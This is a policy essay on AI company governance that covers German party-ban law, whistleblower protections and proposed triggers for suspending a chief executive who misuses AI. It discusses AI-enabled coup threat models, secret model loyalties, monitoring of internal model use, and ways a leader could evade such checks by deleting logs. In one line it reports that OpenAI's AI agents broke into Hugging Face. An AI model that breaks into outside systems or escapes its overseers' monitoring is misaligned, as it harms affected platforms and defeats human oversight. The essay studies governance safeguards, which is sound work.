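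State branches have fared worse in court. A higher administrative court rejected the Lower Saxony branch's urgent challenge to its own upgraded classification, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos*. The evidence may be stronger against some branches than against the party as a whole.

The Cologne ruling suggests that the hardest part of a case for banning the AfD would be proving the party's aims. In the NPD case, the Constitutional Court's judges were sure of the party's aims but doubted its strength. Nobody doubts the AfD's strength, so its lawyers would contest the aims. The Cologne ruling does not decide whether the Constitutional Court could ban the AfD, because the two courts apply different laws.

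### The ban debate in late 2026

On September 6, 2026, the AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, where the state intelligence service has classified the party's branch as extremist since 2023. Xinhua's *Saxony-Anhalt elects first AfD state parliament president in Germany* (2026) puts the party's share at 43.8%, short of a majority. The AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, wants the state parliament to elect him on December 8, which would make him the first AfD politician to lead a German state. *Keine Mehrheit für AfD-Mann Siegmund in Sicht* reports that the party lacks the votes to elect him.

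Supporters of a ban were pressing their case before the election. The GFF, a civil rights group, concluded in a June legal opinion that the AfD is unconstitutional, according to Nichau's *unerwartet* (2026), a blog post. In August at least 1,051 jurists demanded that politicians start proceedings immediately, under the motto "act before it is too late", as ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported. Two prominent politicians, Cem Özdemir and Boris Pistorius, proposed a narrower case against four eastern state branches. The law allows the court to limit a ban to an independent part of a party. A narrower case would avoid much of the difficulty the Cologne judges raised about treating the whole party as hostile.

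Opponents of a ban mostly worry about the consequences. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running account of the dispute, records their arguments. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the hurdles were "very, very high". Boris Rhein, who leads the state of Hesse, warned that a case could take years and still fail. Markus Söder, the head of Merz's Bavarian sister party, feared making martyrs of the AfD. Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar, argued that a ban would damage trust in the state without addressing the problems that drive people to the party. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

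By December 5, none of the three bodies entitled to apply for a ban on the AfD had done so. The federal and state interior ministers had just met without agreeing on a joint position, according to *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*. *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports a push for a federal and state working group before the heads of the state governments meet on December 10. AfD co-leader Alice Weidel expects an application in 2027, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag* (2026).

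### Too weak to ban, or too strong

The NPD and the AfD illustrate the main objection to the 2017 test. The court cannot ban a movement until it is strong enough that it could succeed, and by then a ban may no longer be possible.

The law sets no upper limit on the size of a party that can be banned, and a stronger party meets the last requirement more easily. The obstacles to banning a large party are political. A party with many seats can influence the bodies that apply for bans. With more than a third of the seats in one chamber, it can also block the election of constitutional judges there, though a 2024 amendment lets the other chamber elect them instead. And if the court bans a party with millions of voters, it may lose the public acceptance it depends on.

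The threshold formula shows how the time to act can open and close. For a party, *p* is the chance that it has hostile aims multiplied by the chance that it would achieve them. Suppose the judges are 95% sure of the aims, and take the earlier costs (*W* = 1, *M* = 19, *F* = 2):

- While the party is tiny, it has a 1% chance of success, so *p* is about 1%. A ban has an 80% chance of holding, which puts the threshold at 7.5%, and a ban is premature.
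- When its chance of success reaches 20%, *p* is 19%. If a ban now has an even chance of holding, the threshold is 15%, and a ban is justified.
- When its chance of success reaches 30%, *p* is 28.5%. If a ban has only a one-in-four chance of holding, the threshold is 35%, and the case for a ban has gone.

The test therefore leaves a period for action, so the objection does not show a contradiction in it. But that period may be short, and a court case can last longer. The Communist Party case took almost five years, and the second NPD case took more than three.

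Defenders of the test can point to the Socialist Reich Party, which won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951. The government applied for a ban that November, and the court granted it eleven months later. Defenders can also argue that the test requires only a possibility of success, so the state does not have to wait until a party is close to power. Even before success is possible, the state can monitor a party and withdraw its funding.

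This reply is convincing about the law but less convincing about the politicians who have to use it. Article 21 permits an application, but in practice politicians decide whether and when to make one. They have reasons to wait, because a small party doesn't seem worth the trouble and a large one has voters they hope to win back. The AfD has been large enough to meet the last requirement for years.

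The Turkish case suggests that a party's strength does not rule out a ban but can limit what the ban achieves. In January 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Welfare Party, an Islamist party with more seats in parliament than any other, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2003. By then former members had founded a new party, the AKP, and won the 2002 election. The AKP ran on a more moderate program, so the ban may have changed the movement's behavior, at least for a time, but it did not keep the movement's leaders out of power.

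### What a company lacks

Germany divides this work among three groups. An intelligence service gathers the evidence, elected politicians bring the case, and judges with no stake in the outcome decide it after hearing the accused party. At OpenAI, four directors did all three jobs, and one of them had written the case against Altman. A company has no constitutional court, and Delaware's judges let the board assess how great the danger is.

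A board also needs less protection against error than a democracy does, because banning a party takes a choice away from its voters, whereas a chief executive has no constitutional right to the job. A board must act faster too, since it can't spend three years on its decision. Both are reasons for a lower threshold than the German one.

The main difference is in what accusers can prove. The NPD published its aims but lacked the strength to achieve them, while a chief executive with exclusive control of very powerful AI might have the strength and would have strong reason to hide the aim. If there is a 2% chance that the chief executive would try to seize power and a 50% chance that the attempt would succeed, *p* is 1%, about the same as for the tiny party above. But nearly all the uncertainty is about the chief executive's intentions. A board that copied the German test exactly would have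 to prove hostile aims before doing more than watch, and a careful chief executive would not provide that proof.

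## Staff at AI companies: what they must believe before they act

A chief executive can hide a plan from the board more easily than from the engineers who run the company's models. Those engineers can't remove anyone, but they can report what they have seen, refuse to take part, resign, or organize with colleagues. Each of these steps requires different evidence.

Suppose an engineer finds that the chief executive ordered logging switched off for a private copy of the company's strongest model. Logs record who gave a model which instructions, so without them nobody can check what the chief executive is doing with it. The order might be part of a plan to seize power. It might also protect merger talks or classified government work, or an assistant might have misunderstood a request. If 30% of dangerous leaders and 5% of harmless ones would give such an order, finding it raises the estimated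 chance that the chief executive is dangerous from the earlier 2% to about 11%.

A director who expected an even chance of failure would not remove anyone at 11%, since the threshold in that example was 15%. The threshold for reporting is much lower. Suppose a needless report does a fiftieth of the harm of a wrongful removal (*W* = 0.02), and a report would prevent the feared harm one time in ten, which cuts the expected harm averted from 19 to 1.9. The threshold is then about 1%.

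An engineer who refuses an order has to judge only the order, not the plan behind it. But the law can protect refusing less than it protects reporting. A California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that the state's general whistleblower law protects a refusal only if the activity would actually have broken a law. Someone who reports the same activity needs only a reasonable belief that it was unlawful.

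Resigning requires no proof, though it can cost a great deal of money and removes a witness from the company. Organizing requires evidence that colleagues can check for themselves, because few will take a risk on one person's word. A petition about a setting that only three people can see is therefore unlikely to win much support.

### Reporting under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its special protection for reports of danger covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). Those incidents include harmful tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading would cover anyone who works on information security,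 while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. An engineer who maintains the logs has a fair claim under the broad reading. Companies often use contractors to test models for danger, but contractors have no claim because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety stemming from a catastrophic risk. According to the text on FindLaw, the employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

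Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees, who need only believe "in good faith" that they are reporting a danger or violation. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The engineer's discovery could therefore reach the board without passing through the chief executive, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's directors depended on two executives who chose to approach them.

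The channel's lower standard can mislead the people who use it. LawAI notes that someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them. In the logging case, the company could easily identify the reporter, because few people could have noticed the change. A quarter is also a long time to leave a model unmonitored.

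The engineer may do better to report a breach of the company's own published rules. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties" and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. If the company promised in its framework to log all internal use, the chief executive's order breaks that promise and therefore the law.

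Any employee could report that violation, including one outside the safety team. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) prints the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of law. If the framework does not mention logging, this law may not protect the report. The engineer should read the framework first, then report the missing logs and the rule they break, without any theory about a coup.

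An employee who is punished for making a report has some help in court. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But LawAI calculates that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per retaliation violation, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

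### The same discovery under other laws

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026. It protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe", when they reported, that their information was true and fell within the directive's scope. They may report suspected breaches that have happened or are "very likely to occur", and attempts to conceal them. It also covers contractors, shareholders and directors. LawAI notes that it extends to family members, which matters in an industry where couples often both work for AI companies.

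An engineer in a European office would have to connect the missing logs to a duty in the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to keep the models secure, and switching off the logs could undermine both. The company might answer that the private copy was for research on an unreleased model, and the act largely exempts such research. That answer would be weaker if the company already sold the same model in Europe.

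The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect someone who "reasonably believes" that they are reporting an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. It defines a vulnerability as a security failure or lapse that could let someone obtain the technology by theft or other means, which might include an unlogged copy. A violation includes failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, explains that workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay.

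Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025. Twenty-two groups have urged the committee responsible to take it up, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and had not become law by that August. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) consider the bill strong overall but find that it might not protect evaluators hired to test models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The second gap matters for the logging case because the rule most clearly broken might be California's.

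New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, contained no whistleblower section when the legislature passed it in 2025. Staff in New York rely on the state's general law, which also covers independent contractors and protects reports of danger as well as illegality. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Regardless of what SB 315 offers them, staff in Illinois can use the state's general Whistleblower Act, which requires only a "good faith belief".

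| Law | Who may be told | What the engineer must believe | Main obstacle in the logging case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger | Attorney general, federal authority, superior, covered colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The definition mostly leaves out misuse that a person directs |
| California's general law | Government agency, superior, colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law | The published framework may not promise logging |
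| EU directive and AI Act | Internal channel or public authority; the public in limited cases | Reasonable grounds to believe the report is true and within scope | The copy may count as research |
| New York's general law | Supervisor or public body, usually after trying to alert the employer | Reasonable belief in a violation, or in a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | No log is evidence of secrecy, not yet of danger |
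| Illinois's general law | Government agency or superior | Good-faith belief in a violation or a similar danger | The same |
| Proposed federal act | Congress, Justice Department, superior | Reasonable belief in a vulnerability or violation | Congress has not passed it |

None of the American laws in the table protects an engineer who goes straight to a newspaper. The EU directive protects an engineer who goes to a newspaper if earlier reports led to no proper action, or if the engineer reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

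### Being honestly mistaken

Suppose an investigation finds that the company's lawyers had approved the order to protect a confidential merger, and that a second system was recording everything. The engineer was wrong, but the law would usually still protect them.

JD Supra's *Wage Complaints in California* describes *Contreras v. Green Thumb*, a case under California's general whistleblower law in which an employee complained about pay and misread the statute he relied on. The appeals court held that he needed reasonable cause to believe that his employer had broken a law, but did not have to prove that it had. SB 53 uses the same phrase, so judges will probably read it the same way. The EU directive's preamble states that a person who makes an honest mistake remains protected, and the wording of the federal bill suggests the same.

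A "reasonable" belief still requires more than sincerity, except in Illinois. An engineer who had seen the changed setting and the order behind it could point to specific facts, while one who had only heard at lunch that the chief executive was "running something off the books" might be just as sincere but have no claim. The safest course is to save whatever company rules allow, check the framework, and ask the person who runs the logging system one question. But a question can alert the chief executive, a risk that Altman's directors took seriously enough to skip most of their interviews.

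### A seizure of power as a legal danger

The engineer's worst fear, that a chief executive will take control of a government, does not fit California's definition of catastrophic risk well. The definition requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chief executive could take control through blackmail, surveillance and manipulation of officials without reaching either threshold.

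The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evades the control of its developer or user. A model that attacks a ministry because the chief executive told it to is acting under human direction and obeying its user. LawAI concludes that the definition leaves out crimes that a person directs a model to commit, however large. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could be a further problem for an employee who fears that officials would cooperate with the chief executive.

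A lawyer could argue that a model with a hidden loyalty to one person has escaped its developer's control, even if that person is the chief executive, because the developer is the company. That reading seems sensible, but no court has tested it, and the engineer would still have to link the model to mass casualties or enormous damage.

The general laws help only a little. Hacking or extortion to gain power would be a crime, and an employee with reasonable cause to believe it had happened could report it, but so far the chief executive has only turned off a log. The AI Act and the federal bill have wider definitions. Systemic risk under the act includes serious effects on public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", and the bill mentions national security. A planned takeover could meet either description, though the EU directive would still require a breach of the act.

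California's narrow wording is defensible, because employees could otherwise describe almost any dispute about a powerful executive as a threat to democracy, and companies would have little idea which reports they had to protect. But legislators could have named some observable acts, such as secretly exempting one person from monitoring, without protecting every suspicion about motives. Instead, they narrowed the bill. San Francisco Public Press reports that late changes left out many job roles and circumstances, and Tech Policy Press warns that the remaining qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

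### The 2024 letter and what changed

Before SB 53, staff who feared a danger that was not yet illegal had little legal protection. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

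That June, he and twelve others published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks involved nothing yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

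Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter accused the company of recklessness with few details. The signatories could answer that confidentiality was what they were protesting. Still, readers had no incident to judge, and the letter worked better as a request for new rules than as a warning about any particular leader.

OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from the bans on criticism, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. California's anonymous channel meets part of the letter's second request. American law still largely fails to meet the fourth request, which concerns going public.

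People have also become more willing to sign their names. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. By July 28, 2026, 1,134 people, mostly employees of AI companies, had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and 867 of them gave their names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026). Signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own chief executive, so the list is weak evidence that an engineer who knew a secret would report it.

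Two disputes at OpenAI give such an engineer reason to hesitate. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. In October OpenAI faced protests over its dismissal of safety staff who had helped investigate how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that three former employees replied publicly to the allegations against them. They said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI defended it as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

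Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right in either case. Other employees do not know either when they decide whether to speak up, and some will keep quiet even if the company had good reasons.

### How staff pressed Greg Brockman

OpenAI's employees had more success in 2026 with a complaint about the politics of Greg Brockman, who had returned as president with Altman in 2023. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). Fortune (2025) reported that the group started with $100 million to support politicians friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026.

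Some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he had made it in a personal capacity. The super PAC had spent millions against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Employees were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability.

OpenAI staff knew about the money and could see how the group spent it, but they did not know how close the group was to the company. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the relationship, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for employees. In it, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that employees who took part in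 politics spoke only for themselves, and that no outside political group represented its views.

Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction for people at OpenAI, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly. *The New York Times* revealed the message at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

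Some staff were not satisfied with the June statement. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that in July seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Brockman's. That was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

People disagree about how much the employees achieved. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits them in its headline. Guardrails Alliance attributes the reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an interest in presenting its rival's loss as a victory for its own cause. Brockman's message gives some support for crediting the employees, since he mentioned the effect on colleagues and wrote it soon after the May meeting.

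But the second donation had been due in the first quarter of 2026, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane. Brockman also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending, so he may have been losing enthusiasm anyway. The phrase "at this time" also left him free to give again. "Forced" is too strong, although the staff's complaints probably made it easier for him to stop.

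The super PAC also lost little from the concession, since it kept his first $25 million and had another $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz's two founders. The employees may have had more effect on OpenAI's own policy. In the weeks after they objected, the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed the stricter SB 315. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, which it had spent months attacking by targeting Bores.

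Transformer doubts that staff got the whole truth in return. Lehane had advised on the super PAC's creation. In May Nathan Leamer, the head of an affiliated group, had named OpenAI as one of its funders and said that corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, but employees who welcomed the June statement had no way to check.

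The staff who confronted Lehane objected to a donation that everyone knew about, so they didn't have to predict what Brockman would do or prove a bad motive. Brockman could meet their main demand by not donating again. The engineer who discovers that logs are missing would have neither advantage, because colleagues could not see the evidence and the chief executive could turn logging back on without revealing what had happened while it was off.

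## Proposals for written triggers at AI companies

The engineer's colleagues would find it easier to act if the company had already agreed that nobody may switch off the logs and decided what happens to a chief executive who does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published who can remove their directors, but neither appears to have published a rule like that or named any act that obliges the board to suspend or investigate its chief executive.

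### What the companies have published

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two groups that share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote that share, its votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

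Anthropic says that its board, not the trust, chooses and oversees the chief executive. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who feared the chief executive would therefore have to act through the directors, either by persuading them to act or by replacing them.

Replacing the trust's directors could be slow. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), one of the four has a special status. If the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a staff vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The staff vote covers only one seat, but without that seat the trust's directors would have three votes out of seven. A written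 definition of misconduct would be useful. If it included shielding a chief executive from an inquiry, the trustees could remove a director for that without risking a staff vote.

In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Amodei; his sister Daniela, who chairs the board; and an investor. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own suspension, but a tie would still leave him in office.

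The trustees also depend on the company for information. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains that trustees may ask for information and that the company may withhold some of it. According to loops, the company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust agreement was not public in early October, so it could contain a stricter duty.

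OpenAI made its undertakings in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum with California under which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. These are real powers over directors and models, but as described there, they don't require anyone to investigate a chief executive.

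Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce that problem. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, observes the commercial board without a vote. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI might ask to modify the undertakings.

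### What the safety frameworks leave to the chief executive

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

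Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto. Unless someone else is given the final say, the chief executive will usually have it. OpenAI says that an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Few companies described anyone inside the company who could check such a decision. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

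Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. For triggers, though, the document is what matters, because staff cannot coordinate around an unwritten habit. Better rules also seem feasible. A company that adopted the best governance practices found across the twelve would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

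A framework would be a good place for a trigger because a large developer in California must follow the framework it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is unclear. But a company can rewrite its framework, and some have softened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

### Listing forbidden acts

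Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) recommends that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and secure their systems so that nobody can install one. It also recommends that they prevent unauthorized use of models without safeguards, and tell several independent parties what their models can do and how they are using their computing power. These measures protect models and control access to them, but they don't set out grounds for dismissing anyone. A company could easily extend them to a leader by forbidding its chief executive to order that a model be given a secret loyalty, to use a model without its safeguards, or to run a model that leaves no record.

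Such acts are better triggers than bad character. Harmless leaders should rarely commit them, so each one is fairly strong evidence. Engineers can check whether a log exists without knowing why someone removed it. The directors also don't need to prove that the chief executive wanted to overthrow anyone, which is the hardest part of the accusation to prove.

However, someone has to monitor whether a trigger has been met. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI company could accumulate power undetected by using its advanced models internally. They recommend that companies write rules on which employees may use which internal models, have a team monitor this use, and have a board supervise it. For a trigger aimed at the chief executive, the monitoring team would have to report to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

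A careful leader can avoid every act on a list of triggers and still get the same result. If the company forbids unlogged models, the chief executive can keep the logs and have them deleted after a day, or get a subordinate to give the order. A company can respond by forbidding the result rather than the method, for example "any change that stops auditors from seeing how a model was used". This wording covers more evasions, but it also covers an honest engineer's botched update, and broadening it further brings it closer to a general standard.

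Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules are worth writing for common conduct, because lawmakers do the work once and the rules are used many times. For rare and varied conduct, it takes less work to state a general standard and let a judge decide later what it requires. No chief executive has yet tried to seize a government with AI, so Kaplow's reasoning favors a standard. But Kaplow compared only the work of making and applying law. A board must also get several thousand employees to agree within a weekend that their leader crossed a line, and detailed rules are much better for that. OpenAI's directors relied on a general standard, candor, and lost the argument within days.

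A company can use both a list of acts and a general ground for serious conduct outside it. A listed act could lead to removal, while the general ground could lead only to steps that the board can undo, such as an inquiry or a short leave. Madison's worry about "maladministration" applies less if so vague a ground can lead to three weeks' leave but not removal. The list would also need a named judge and a procedure, both of which Honduras's Article 239 lacked.

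Nobody has a good solution for a leader who gets permission for exemptions. A persuasive chief executive could ask the safety committee to approve one for a government client, another for a security test and a third for a merger, and each request might be reasonable. The company also writes its own list of triggers, so it can leave out anything its leader is likely to do.

### Records of who decided what

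*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI company record every important decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would also name any manager who overrode a warning. Someone would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary without the names of those who objected.

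The proposal concerns decisions about AI systems, such as whether to release a model, not the removal of leaders. If OpenAI had applied it to its leaders in 2023, the directors could have looked up whether anyone had excused GPT-4 Turbo from its safety review instead of relying on screenshots. It would also have protected Altman better if Kwon really had told him that no review was necessary.

Records can also protect a leader whose decision turns out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision rather than its result, by asking whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They compare judging by results to judging a surgeon by death rate, which the surgeon can keep down by refusing the sickest patients.

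They add that each AI agent should have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, and must never write its own activity log. The rule about logs matters more if a chief executive replaces staff with AI systems, because those systems might be loyal to the person under suspicion.

Mandatory records can help expose a leader planning to seize power, even though the leader would not record the plan. If every use of the strongest model must have an entry, an unexplained gap is itself a breach that anyone with access to the logs can see. This works only if someone compares the records with an independent measure of activity, such as how much computing power the company used. Three of the four people behind the proposal also work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them a commercial reason to favor records. They disclose this interest.

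They also ask companies to show that they have used or tested any power to stop an AI system. A company could apply this to its leader by having the security team cut off the chief executive's access to the models for an hour once a year, without warning. The directors would then learn whether anyone on the team knows how to do this, and dares to, before they need it done.

### Graded steps and false alarms

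Bank supervisors follow a ladder of steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance which step comes next. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same for supervisors of AI companies. They suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. Nobody seems to have written such a ladder for an AI company's chief executive, but the idea transfers easily. The company could freeze the leader's access to its models after a specific report. It could require a second signature or impose paid leave on firmer evidence, and dismiss the leader only after an inquiry. The threshold formula and the German ladder both support requiring less evidence for less harmful steps.

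People who hold a strong power often fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had taken many milder steps, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. That is a reason to make the milder steps compulsory. Directors who have a choice will find reasons to delay suspending a friend, and a compulsory rule at least lets them blame the rule for the suspension.

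Compulsory steps will sometimes target the wrong person. In the earlier illustration, 2% of leaders are dangerous, and 30% of those and 1% of the rest would exempt themselves from a model's safeguards. Out of 1,000 leaders, about 6 dangerous and 10 harmless ones would set off the trigger, and the other 14 dangerous ones would not. Most of those caught would be innocent, even though the act is rare and suspicious, so it would make sense to require an inquiry after it but not to make dismissal automatic.

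An executive who wants the top job could also abuse the trigger by reporting every technical breach, or by using the chief executive's account to create one. To guard against this, a company can require a system record as well as a human report, and have an outsider check who made the change. It can also choose the interim leader in advance and exclude anyone who has given evidence. In 2023, OpenAI's directors instead made Murati interim chief executive, although she was the source of most of their documents.

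These precautions do not solve the problem of timing. A rival who has found a real but trivial breach can wait until the week of a share sale to report it, when even a few days of leave would be very costly. A failed leave also does nearly as much damage as a failed dismissal, as Automattic's directors found.

The guardians may also misuse the trigger. A paper described in Fortune calls this danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians may harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they were meant to achieve. A safety committee has less room to misuse a trigger tied to specific acts than a general duty to protect humanity.

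### Notice, investigators and the right to reply

WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's directors for giving Altman no chance to respond, but directors have a good reason not to give notice. A chief executive who learns of a coming vote can delete records, remove directors or take control of the systems the directors are worried about.

American law on public employees offers a way to handle this. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a government employer must give employees who have a legal right to their jobs notice of the charges, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to reply before it dismisses them. The court added that an employer can suspend someone with pay in the meantime if it thinks keeping them at work is too hazardous. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the court allowed a state university to suspend a campus police officer without pay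 and without a prior hearing after police arrested him on a felony charge.

These rulings bind governments, not private companies, but a company can follow the same order of steps. It would first cut off the leader's access to the models, then give notice within hours, hear the leader's reply within days, and only then decide about dismissal. Cutting off access first would put the models and logs out of a chief executive's reach before he or she could retaliate.

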